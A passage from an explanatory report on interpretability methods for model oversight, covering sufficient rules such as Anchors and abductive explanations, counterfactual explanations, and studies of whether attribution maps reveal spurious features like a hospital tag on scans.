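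### Rules that look sufficient because of sampling

Sampling can miss rare failures. A rule that fails for one input in 1,000 would pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time. Watson and colleagues use a significance test to reduce the risk of accepting a rule by luck, but this only helps when failures are common enough to push the rule below its threshold.

When Anchors samples variants of a text, it leaves much of the original in place. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), it replaces each word outside the rule with probability 1/2. With 20 such words, only about one variant in a million has all of them replaced. A rule can therefore pass the test for sufficiency because the remaining words support the same output.

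How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants from the rule. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) checked Anchors' rules for boosted-tree models against the whole input space. It found inputs that contradicted 80.5% of the rules on an income dataset, 3.0% on loans, 84.4% on COMPAS, and over 99% on both German Credit and another recidivism dataset. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that no input should contradict a truly sufficient anchor. That standard is fair only if someone presents the anchor as an absolute guarantee.

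Anchors has also done poorly by its own standard. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) calculated the precision of rules for decision trees, where this calculation is feasible. The paper's methods produced short rules with good precision, while Anchors, set to a threshold of 0.95, produced rules that were neither precise nor short. Anchors' rules often included features that the tree had not tested in reaching its decision.

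An overseer should be careful about inferring that a model depends on a spurious feature because it appears in an anchor alongside proper ones. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' anchors for a recidivism model predicts rearrest for defendants who are male, black and unmarried, with one to five prior offences and a crime not against property. They conclude that the model would be unfair if used for bail. They may well be right, but in one case *A Sea of Words* (2022) found that the default implementation put the word "indie" in four anchors for a model that didn't depend on it. A simple check is to remove race from the rule and measure the precision again.

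Accurate rules can also be uninformative when the audited party supplies them. *XAudit* (2022) studied an auditor of linear classifiers who receives anchors with perfect precision. It proves a worst-case bound on the number of queries the auditor needs, which is comparable to the bound without explanations.

### Computing a guaranteed rule

Finding one abductive explanation is quick for some models, such as decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. Marques-Silva notes that it is hard in theory for random forests, though solvers often find one in practice, and that it has been difficult for medium-sized and large neural networks since the first attempts.

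The solver for a neural network is usually a verifier. It calculates a lower bound on how far the chosen class's score exceeds every other class's score, across all permitted inputs. If that bound is above zero, no permitted change can alter the output. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem in two, according to whether a particular unit is active, and tries again on each part. It also searches for a counterexample, a permitted input that changes the output. The number of parts can grow exponentially, so in practice each query has a time limit.

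*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) shows how time limits affect the rule, using a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features, each allowed to vary by up to 0.6. The standard method releases one feature at a time and keeps it fixed if the verifier runs out of time. The paper's alternative marks such a feature as unknown and lets it vary in later tests.

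| Feature | Standard method | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Output fixed, so release | Same |
| 6 | Counterexample, so keep | Same |
| 7 | Time ran out, so keep | Time ran out, so mark as unknown |
| 8 | Output fixed, so release | Counterexample, so keep |
| 9 | Time ran out, so keep | Counterexample, so keep |

The standard rule, {6, 7, 9}, guarantees the output for changes of this size, but it may not be minimal. It includes features 7 and 9 only because the verifier didn't finish, so their presence doesn't show that the model needs them. The alternative rule is longer, but it separates the features with a counterexample from the one whose status remains unknown.

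De Palma and colleagues tested networks with between 20 and 230,000 activations (units whose response the verifier may have to split). On the smallest, their algorithm took 21 seconds on average to explain a handwritten digit, compared with 183 seconds for testing pixels one by one. The largest had 17.2 million parameters and special training to resist small changes, and its figures are averages over only three images per dataset. A standard rule took about four hours per digit and fixed 452 of the 784 pixels, and the verifier found no counterexample for any of those 452. The alternative took about 74 minutes per digit and found counterexamples for 207 of 457 pixels. On small colour photographs, the standard rule took over seven hours per image.

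Those guarantees are distance-restricted, meaning they cover only inputs close to the original, so a spurious rule proves less. For the digits, each pixel outside the rule could change by at most a quarter of its brightness range. Suppose a verifier found that the pixels of a hospital tag guarantee a flag under the same limit. The opacity might still be visible in every permitted image, so the result wouldn't show that the tag would trigger a flag without the opacity.

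*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) handles deep networks that earlier logic-based methods couldn't, and produces visualisations within seconds, but its explanations remain large and complex. Depth is only part of the difficulty, because each input feature may also need its own query. In tests on digits, *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) found that the runtime of VeriX, an established tool for abductive explanations, grew only moderately with the number of layers. Current language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network De Palma and colleagues verified.

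Listing all the rules is harder still. The usual algorithm picks a set of features not yet known to be sufficient or insufficient and checks which it is. If the set is sufficient, the algorithm shrinks it to an abductive explanation. If not, it finds a contrastive set among the features outside it. The algorithm then excludes every set whose sufficiency can be determined from this result and picks another. Each step needs more solver calls, and the number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of features.

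A summary of the list can also mislead. Amoukou and Brunel propose scoring each feature by the share of sufficient rules that contain it. For the scan, all three features score 1/2, even though the tag is sufficient on its own and the opacity isn't.

### What rules reveal that scores don't

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) compares Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets on models simple enough to read. One model rates a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the output is 0.7. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", while the only minimal sufficient subset is {nice}. The subset shows that the model didn't need both words to give 0.7, which a reader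 can't tell from the Shapley values alone.

The explanations disagree more on "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which scores 0.9. The subset is {very, good}, but "nice" has a Shapley value of 0.367 and "very" only 0.116. Both explanations are correct. "Nice" ranks higher than "very" because it would have kept the score at 0.7 if "good" had been missing.

A sufficient rule can leave out features the model used. Another of their models adds up scores for opinions about a beer's appearance, smell and taste. A beer with an amazing appearance (+1), a good smell (+0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6) scores 1. The minimal sufficient subset is {amazing, appearance}, because the other two opinions cancel out. If either of those had been spurious, the rule would not have shown it. The Shapley values give credit to words about smell and taste, but they don't show that the two cancel exactly.

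Masking words can also create a rule that doesn't describe the original decision. Suppose a model that rates only taste is given "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." It attaches each opinion to the nearest aspect, so the second "amazing" applies to the smell. But if "smell" and the first "amazing" are masked, the second "amazing" attaches to "Tastes" and produces the same score. The search returns two subsets, one for each "amazing", and only one reflects how the model scored the original text. The Shapley values help in this case, because the first "amazing" gets 0.42 and the second gets 0.08.

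Camburu and colleagues suggest using both kinds of explanation together. Their examples show that neither kind makes the other redundant, but because the models are hand-written, the examples can't show how often the two conflict in trained networks.

### When a few pixels are enough

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for finding sufficient input subsets in trained models. The method masks features one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the model's confidence least. Once everything is masked, it restores features in reverse order until the confidence passes a threshold. It then sets those features aside and searches the rest for another subset, stopping when the remaining features are not enough to pass the threshold. The subsets never overlap, so the method can miss a rule that shares a feature with one it has already found.

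In a test on a network that rated the aroma of beers from written reviews, the sentences that human annotators had marked as describing the aroma were often not enough on their own to preserve the network's decision. On DNA sequences, the sufficient subsets matched known biological patterns more closely than those found by alternative methods. A small sufficient subset can therefore indicate good reasoning as well as bad.

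The results for images were more worrying. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On average, the networks needed under 5% of an image's pixels to reach 99% confidence. When the researchers kept the best 5% of pixels in each test image and blanked the rest, one network's accuracy was 92.5%, the same as on full images. With a random 5% of pixels, its accuracy was 10%, no better than chance. Four people shown only the best 5% of pixels classified 19.2% of images correctly.

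On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a network called Inception v3 needed only 9% of an image, on average, to reach 90% confidence. The sufficient pixels were often near the borders. In a photograph of a pizza, they mostly traced the plate and the table behind it.

These results prove that the networks can make confident predictions without anything a person would recognise, but not that they did not use the pizza in the full photograph. A mostly blank image is very unlike the training data, and a rule found by masking may be an artefact, as it was for the second "amazing". The subsets were also specific to each network. One network classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a separately trained network of the same design reached only 25.8% on them.

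Carter and colleagues argue that the pixels contain real patterns in the data, because new networks trained only on such subsets reached nearly full accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it seems because a trained network also chose the pixels in the test images, so their positions could reveal that network's answer. A better reason for concern is that wrongly classified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them.

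Two remedies made the subsets larger: averaging several networks, and randomly blanking a fifth of the pixels during training and use. For one network, the blanking raised accuracy on corrupted images from 69.4% to 75.5% but lowered it on ordinary images from 92.5% to 91.0%.

All the networks in these experiments were convolutional, a design that many newer image models don't use, so the results don't settle whether newer models overinterpret images as badly. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) applied the same method to language models that work with code, so the method isn't limited to images or older designs.

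### Inputs that never occur

A model in use would hardly ever receive a mostly blank photograph. Critics similarly object that an abductive explanation's guarantee has to cover unrealistic inputs, and Marques-Silva acknowledges this objection.

A rule that holds for all inputs also holds for the realistic ones, so including impossible inputs doesn't weaken the proof that a spurious feature can determine a decision. But impossible inputs can make rules longer and hide which features matter. Suppose the tag triggers a flag on every real scan, but the model never flags an image that is black except for the tag. Then {tag} is not an abductive explanation, and the solver has to add some part of the lung to exclude the black image. The new rule looks partly medical, although the tag alone is enough for every real scan.

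One option is to learn which combinations of features are realistic and require the rule to hold only for those. Létoffé and colleagues describe a simpler version that checks the rule only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data. Amoukou and Brunel instead require the output to stay the same with high probability under the real data distribution. Calculating that probability exactly is hard even for simple models, so they estimate it with a random forest.

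Amoukou and Brunel's rules are also stricter than anchors in one respect. An anchor's precision is an average over all the inputs the rule covers, so a rule for incomes between £20,000 and £40,000 could meet a 95% threshold and still fail for everyone who earns £39,000. Amoukou and Brunel require the rule to hold with high probability at every income in the range.

However, restricting the inputs to realistic scans can make an entry count as a sufficient rule even though the model never uses it. In the hospital example, scans from portable machines always carry the tag, and the model ignores the type of machine. "Portable machine" therefore guarantees a flag among realistic scans, but not among all possible inputs, because a portable scan without the tag might not be flagged. The restricted rule would also stop working if the hospital changed how it tags its scans, whereas {tag} would still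 hold because its guarantee covers all possible inputs.

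## What can be inferred from a counterfactual?

If changing only the tag on a scan changes the model's output, the model's decision on that scan depends on the tag. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on the scan with and without the change. An importance score can't support as firm a conclusion. The tag may still have played a part if a counterfactual changes the output without changing the tag, or if a search finds no change to the tag that alters the output.

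Wachter and colleagues make this point about race, using a law-school model as an example. The model, a small neural network, predicted students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT entrance exam. For each of five students, the researchers searched for the smallest change to these inputs that would bring the predicted grade to the average. With their preferred distance measure, the counterfactuals for the two black students changed race to white as well as the LSAT score, while those for the three white students changed only the LSAT score. An auditor who saw only the white students' counterfactuals would have found no sign that the model used race.

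The black students' counterfactuals changed both race and LSAT score, so an overseer needs to check them further by keeping the new LSAT score, restoring the original race and running the model again. If the prediction changes, the model depends on race at that score. The same check works on the scan. Removing the tag and the fever clears the flag, and putting the tag back restores it, so the model depends on the tag for a patient who has an opacity but no fever. The tag makes no difference for this patient, who does have a fever.

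### Why a failed search proves little

An incomplete search may miss the closest counterfactual. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, distinguish strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual is the closest input with a different output, so every nearer input must get the original output. A weak counterfactual is any input with a different output, and it guarantees nothing about other inputs. Practical methods return weak counterfactuals because they search only locally, for example by following the gradient. If a method reports that £15,000 more income would have secured a loan, £5,000 might have been enough. For a single feature with few possible values, an overseer can avoid this problem by trying every value.

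Trying every value doesn't help if the decision is overdetermined. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues give a model with three yes-or-no features that outputs 1 if

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5.

Suppose x₁ is a medical sign, x₂ and x₃ are two spurious features, and all three are present. The total is 0.6. Removing either spurious feature leaves 0.5, so the output stays the same, but removing both leaves 0.4 and the output changes. An auditor who tested the suspect features one at a time would find that neither changes the output. The auditor should also test them together, although the number of combinations doubles with each added feature.

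A valid counterfactual also reveals little about how the model treats other inputs. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. They prove that counterfactuals are not informative if we know only that the model is differentiable, because such a model could still do almost anything on other inputs. Counterfactuals become informative if we know a limit on how fast the output can change. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances, current local explanations are meaningless for audits. That conclusion is too strong for a question about one decision, which changing only the tag can settle. But their proof is a good reason not to extend the answer to the next patient or the next version of the model. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) reports that replacing only a model's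 final classifying part can change its counterfactuals while its accuracy stays largely the same.

### How the distance measure selects the answer

Most decisions have many counterfactuals, and the one a method returns depends on how it measures distance. Suppose a lender approves applicants if

income + $7,500 × years in current job ≥ $60,000.

An applicant who earns $45,000 and has spent one year in the job reaches only $52,500. To find the closest counterfactual, a method needs a scale that sets how much income is equivalent to one year in the job. Methods usually take this scale from the training data. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a year might equal $5,000 in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's.

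| Distance | Income that counts as one year | Closest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | $5,000 | One more year in the job |
| Sum of the changes | $10,000 | $7,500 more income |
| Sum of the squared changes | $5,000 | About $2,300 more income and eight more months in the job |

If the distance measure treats $5,000 of income as equal to one year, a $7,500 rise counts as 1.5 years, so waiting one year is the closer counterfactual. The rise becomes the closer one if $10,000 equals a year, because it then counts as only 0.75 years. Squaring the changes penalises one large change more than two small ones, so the search spreads the change over both features. All three counterfactuals are true of the same model, so their differences are not a sign of error.

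Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in real data. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39. With a plain squared distance, the counterfactual lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the LSAT score, because grade averages span a much smaller range than LSAT scores. When the researchers adjusted for how much each feature varies, the counterfactual lowered the LSAT score to 34 and left the grade average at 3.0. For another student, the plain squared distance produced a grade average of −1.6.

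Other choices also affect which counterfactuals a method returns. *P²CE* (2026) describes distances based on the average change, the largest single change and the number of features changed. A method that prioritises changing as few features as possible (sparsity) would reject the mixed counterfactual in the table. A diversity term, like the one in DiCE, would favour a set that covers both income and time in the job. But *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) notes that closeness and diversity often conflict, so methods usually combine them in a weighted score.

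*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) proposes keeping every counterfactual that no other beats on all the measures, then choosing the one nearest to an ideal point. This avoids weighting the measures, but somebody still has to choose them. The paper also says there are no clear guidelines for judging a counterfactual beyond checking that it changes the output.

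### Unrealistic changes

Some counterfactuals describe a change that nobody could make without also changing other features. The applicant might earn $7,500 more by moving to a new job, but that would reset the years in the job to zero. The total would still be $52,500, and the lender would refuse again. A raise of $3,750 after six more months in the current job would be enough, because both features would have increased. Barocas and colleagues use a similar case to show that a single action often changes several features.

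An overseer who edits a model's input can set each feature separately, but the edited input may be unlike any real case. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, trained a network to read handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The network classified all three edited images as 7s with high confidence. One was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another looked like an image designed to fool the network, and the third was much more plausible as a 7. The first is a poor guide to what a 7 looks like, but it is still useful to an overseer because it proves that a barely visible change can alter the output.

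An edit can also change more than the overseer intended. Painting over a hospital's tag leaves a blank rectangle, and the model might respond to the rectangle. Replacing "woman" with "man" in a pregnant patient's notes creates a contradiction, so a different output wouldn't show that the model treats men and women differently. Rewording can change too little, leaving the facts the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which audits language models on clinical questions, distinguishes real interventions from surface rewording and argues that medical uses need stricter plausibility constraints on edited text.

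### What the remedies cost

With a causal model, which describes how the features affect one another, a search for counterfactuals could change income and time in the job together. Beckers says that complete causal models are notoriously hard to obtain. Wachter and colleagues think companies would find it extremely hard to build accurate ones and explain them to the public. Wachter and colleagues also argue that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for errors without a causal model.

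Writing rules that forbid impossible combinations, such as an applicant with more years in the job than years of age, takes less work, but the rules exclude only what somebody thought to forbid. Other methods train a second model on the data and search only among inputs that this model treats as realistic. Altmeyer and colleagues object that the explanation then depends partly on the second model, so a convincing image of a 7 may not reflect what the classifier learned. Their method, ECCCo, steers the search towards inputs that the classifier itself treats as typical of the new class. It needs access to the classifier's gradients, and its results look realistic only if the classifier has learned realistic patterns.

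Plausibility is also hard to measure. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) says there are no agreed metrics for it. Some metrics would also penalise the evidence an overseer is looking for. For example, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) describes one that checks whether two independently trained classifiers also assign the changed input to the new class. Suppose a model stops flagging a very ill patient's scan when someone removes the tag. Two classifiers that had never learned to use the tag would still flag the scan, so the counterfactual would score badly even though it is excellent evidence that the model relies on a spurious feature.

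Checks on the edit itself suit an overseer better. The overseer can add the same blank rectangle to a part of the scan with no tag, or ask a clinician whether the edited notes still make sense. These checks mainly take people's time, which limits how many decisions an audit can cover.

### Guarantees that no method can combine

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Leila Amgoud and Martin Cooper ask which guarantees a counterfactual method can offer at the same time. Their example is a model that suggests an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It suggests the beach if the day is hot. It suggests the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it suggests the cinema.

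A necessary reason names values in the original input, as in "if it had not been hot, the suggestion would have been different." A sufficient reason names new values, as in "if it had been mild, the suggestion would have been different." These are the most important of the nine axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | The method always returns at least one explanation |
| Equivalence | Inputs with the same output get the same explanations |
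| Feasibility | The explanation contains only values from the original input |
| Novelty | The explanation contains only values that are not in the original input |
| Sceptical validity | Changing all the named values, and nothing else, alters the output whatever the new values are |
| Strong validity | Every input that contains the named values gets a different output |
| Weak validity | Putting the named values into this input alters the output |

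The other two are non-triviality, which rules out empty explanations, and coreness, which allows only values shared by every input with the same output. Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of axioms are impossible. Small examples are enough to show why three of them fail:

- **Success, feasibility and sceptical validity.** On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the model suggests the cinema. It still does so if the day becomes mild, if the friend prefers climbing, or if the day becomes mild and the friend prefers skiing. No part of this input is certain to alter the output when it changes.
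- **Success, novelty and strong validity.** Suppose a model answers yes if exactly one of two features, A and B, is present, and the input has only A. The possible new values are "no A" and "B". An input with only B contains both of them and also gets a yes, so they can't guarantee a no.
- **Success, non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility.** Freezing with reading and mild with skiing both lead to the cinema. They have no values in common, so they can't share an explanation that is part of both inputs.

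The combinations that remain possible give five types of counterfactual. Nearly all existing methods, including Wachter's and DiCE, return the weakest type, which satisfies novelty and weak validity. It guarantees only that one specific change to one input alters the output. On the freezing day, for instance, "if your friend had liked skiing" is a valid counterfactual because the model would then suggest the mountains. But on a mild day, the model would still suggest the cinema even if your friend liked skiing.

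An overseer who wants to know that changing a feature to any other value would alter the output must use a method that sometimes returns nothing, and can't treat an empty result as proof that the feature is irrelevant. The choice of method matters less for yes-or-no features, because each has only one other value. When features have more values, checking a necessary reason for a single input is co-NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. Checking a counterfactual of the weakest type takes one run of the model.

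Amgoud and Cooper prefer necessary reasons when they exist, because these reasons are short and cover every alternative value. They consider an explanation useless to people if it guarantees only that some change to the named features would alter the output, without specifying which change. This is true for an applicant who needs to know what to do, but an overseer may need only to know that some change to the tag would alter the output.

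### Advice for the applicant, evidence for the overseer

Researchers use the term recourse for what a person can do to get a different outcome. Good recourse consists of changes the person can make that would work in practice. An overseer, however, needs evidence of what the model depends on, including factors that nobody could change.

One of Beckers' examples shows that a counterfactual can be good evidence about a model but bad advice for an applicant. A bank grants loans based on income and savings. Customers with very large savings also rent safety deposit boxes, so every past applicant with a box got a loan. A model trained to predict the bank's decisions might learn to predict approval for anyone with a box. If the model predicted that the bank would refuse an applicant, adding a box would then be a very simple counterfactual. It is excellent evidence for an overseer, because the box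 alone changes the output and should have no bearing on the loan. It is useless to the applicant, because renting a box would not raise their income or savings and the bank would still refuse. If the bank let the model make the decisions, the advice would work, but only because the model was flawed.

In Asher and colleagues' example, a bank told a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income. She could act on that, but an overseer looking for sex discrimination would learn nothing from it. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals chosen because they are easy to act on can hide that a decision depended largely on race, and can mislead people into thinking they controlled the outcome. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) cites a study in which explanations that avoided features such as race and gender misled people into trusting a model more.

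American credit law comes closer to what an overseer needs, because lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal even if the applicant can't change them. An overseer shouldn't rely on the counterfactuals a lender produces for its customers, because a search for recourse keeps race and sex fixed and looks for changes to features such as income. An audit for discrimination should change race and sex while keeping income and other legitimate features fixed.

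## Do explanations reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature?

An auditor who suspects that a model uses race or a hospital's tag can change that feature and run the model again. A spurious feature that nobody has thought of is harder to catch, because an explanation would first have to draw attention to it. Researchers can measure how well explanations do this by planting a spurious feature in the training data, so that they know what the explanations should reveal.

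### A planted tag, stripe and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran the founding study of this question. They imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

Their experiments covered judging a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds. They added one of three signals (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class, which they call the aligned class. For example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

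A model may ignore a planted signal, so they checked each model with a spurious score. They took inputs that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the aligned class, then added the signal. The score is the share of these inputs that the model then assigned to the aligned class. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

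Without the tag, the scan model does not flag three combinations: no medical signs, opacity alone and fever alone. Adding the tag makes it flag all three, so its spurious score is 1. A model that flags patients with an opacity and either a fever or the tag would score only 1/3, because the tag changes the result only when there is an opacity and no fever. That model would count as neither spurious nor normal. The study therefore compares models that nearly always follow the planted signal with models that almost never do, and these are easier to tell apart than the models many overseers will face.

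### What the attribution maps showed

Adebayo and colleagues tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. They compared the resulting maps using SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity, and counted values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results for the tag are below.

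| Measure | Maps compared | What a high value suggests | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model on tagged images, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | The method finds the tag | 0.47 to 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models, both on untagged images | Nothing looks unusual about the spurious model | 0.32 to 0.75 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models, both on tagged images | The maps look alike whether or not the model uses the tag | 0.45 to 0.73 |
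| False alarm, ideal map | Normal model on tagged images, and a map that marks only the tag | The method blames a tag that the model ignores | 0.41 to 0.81 |

The first and last measures are the most useful to compare, because both score how closely a map resembles one that marks only the tag. If a method were a good test of reliance, the resemblance would be much closer for models that use the tag than for models that don't.

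| Method | Hands: tag used | Hands: tag ignored | Knees: tag used | Knees: tag ignored | Dogs: tag used | Dogs: tag ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

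On the dog photographs, the gradient's map matched the tag slightly better when the model ignored the tag than when the model used it. Guided Backpropagation gave the best matches when the model used the tag, but also some of the worst false alarms, highlighting the tag when the model ignored it. This is probably because, as earlier research found, methods of this type can produce much the same map whatever the upper layers of the network have learned. A map that highlights a tag therefore gives an overseer a reason to test the tag, but is not good evidence that the model relies on it.

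The stripes gave similar results to the tag. None of the methods reliably showed that a model relied on the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it. This is partly because a heatmap can mark the background of a photograph but can't show that the background's sharpness is what matters.

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps fail when the spurious signal is unknown. Their cause-for-concern values support this less well than the paper suggests. For every method except Guided Backpropagation, the values lie between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by the paper's own standard. The maps from spurious and normal models looked different, even on images without the tag. But an engineer who has only one model can't make that comparison, and wouldn't know which difference to worry about.

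Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give an example of why an unknown signal is hard to see. They trained a model to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep. The model learned to rely on the square, so it often mistook sheep without one for cows. For one such mistake, a heatmap from Grad-CAM, an attribution method for image networks, mainly highlighted the sheep. No heatmap of that image could mark the real cause, because the cause was the absence of the square.

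They found the cause by searching the training data instead. Their method looks for the training images that most influenced a prediction, then marks the pixels that made those images influential. The top images were sheep with the red square, and the marked pixels were mostly in the square. The method requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have, and somebody still has to recognise that the square doesn't belong there.

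### How people judged the models

The same 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people reject a bad model. The researchers asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only one of the two groups of participants about possible spurious signals.

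Participants saw either only the model's predictions or one of three kinds of explanation: a SmoothGrad map, a list of influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept (such as the tag) that a person has defined with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
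|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the spurious model. Without a warning, the explanations still lowered its median rating from 4 to 3. The study marks this drop as statistically significant, but a rating of 3 is still far too high to stop a deployment. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model kept its rating of 4, so the drop was specific to the spurious model.

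TCAV tests only concepts that someone has chosen, so despite its success, it isn't a way to discover unknown signals. When Adebayo and colleagues looked only at its scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as particular joints and bones of the hand, they could not tell models that relied on a spurious signal from normal ones.

### The information may be there but invisible

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion about whether explanations reveal unknown spurious signals. They replaced the human viewer with a second machine-learning model, which they used to predict from an explanation whether the explained model relied on a spurious feature.

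They used two datasets of simple computer-drawn shapes and added one of three signals to the images: a small square, a stripe or random noise. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They then trained the judge on explanations of 70 models of each type and tested it on the other 30 of each type, using new images. The judge's accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 0.5.

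With heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, the judge scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on the first dataset and between 0.99 and 1.00 on the second. Most surprisingly, it still scored 0.59 to 0.69 on the first and at least 0.98 on the second when the images did not contain the signal and did not belong to the class where the researchers had planted it. People could see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps.

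Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures. They built an ideal heatmap method that always marks the right region and a random one that produces only noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal method scored 1.000 and the random one 0.965, so a high score may mean very little. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so SSIM evidently depends a lot on how researchers apply it. This weakens any conclusion based on the absolute size of their scores. It matters less when comparing models that use the tag with models that ignore it, since both scores come from the same procedure.

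The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they use "unknown" differently. In the first, the viewer judges one model without being told what to look for. In the second, the judge first studies labelled explanations from 140 models, half of which have learned the signal it must detect. An overseer who had such a collection would already know the signal. The judge might also succeed by detecting a side effect of the planted signal on training, which would not help anyone identify the signal.

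Cardozo and colleagues establish that attributions can contain traces of a spurious feature that people can't see. That is a good reason to look for methods that compare many explanations, or several models, instead of showing people one heatmap at a time.

### Looking for patterns across many heatmaps

A heatmap can look perfectly sensible because the image happens to lack the spurious feature. As Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out, someone would have to inspect a large number of heatmaps before concluding that a model had learned no shortcut. (A shortcut is a spurious feature that a model has come to rely on.)

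An older method called SpRAy reduces this work by sorting heatmaps into clusters of similar ones, so that a person can inspect just a few images from each cluster. Delzer and Bender illustrate it with handwritten digits, where half of the zeros are red and all other digits are white. The heatmaps for zeros form two clusters, one for images the model recognises by colour and one for images it recognises by shape.

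SpRAy did less well in the main tests, which imitate medical projects with little data and a very strong spurious correlation. It performed poorly when the features were complex and when very few images broke the correlation. The second weakness matters because training rewards a shortcut most when there are few exceptions to it.

Delzer and Bender mainly compared ways to repair models. The most consistently effective was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates counterfactual images and adds them to the training data. Its success is indirect evidence that counterfactuals can pick out the features a model relies on, because training on changes to unimportant features would probably not have helped as much. The study also found that repairs can be hard to check, because the validation data contained too few exceptions to the correlation to reliably identify the best version of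 a model.

### Comparing the model with two others

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses attributions to test whether a model relies on a particular suspected shortcut across a whole dataset. The method, OSCAR, can handle features that people can't see. For instance, a network can often tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, but a person looking at a heatmap might not recognise what it had used.

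OSCAR compares three models. The first is the model under audit, such as one that detects fluid around the lungs. The second does the same task but has learned from data in which the suspected attribute, here sex, is balanced across the classes. The third predicts the attribute itself. OSCAR then works as follows:

1. Make an attribution map for every test image with each of the three models.
2. Divide the images into regions and rank the regions of each image by their average importance.
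3. Take the median rank of each region across all images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Measure how strongly the audited model's ranking correlates with the attribute model's ranking, after removing whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain.

A high result suggests that the audited model uses the parts of the input that one would use to determine the patient's sex, and that the task itself doesn't explain this.

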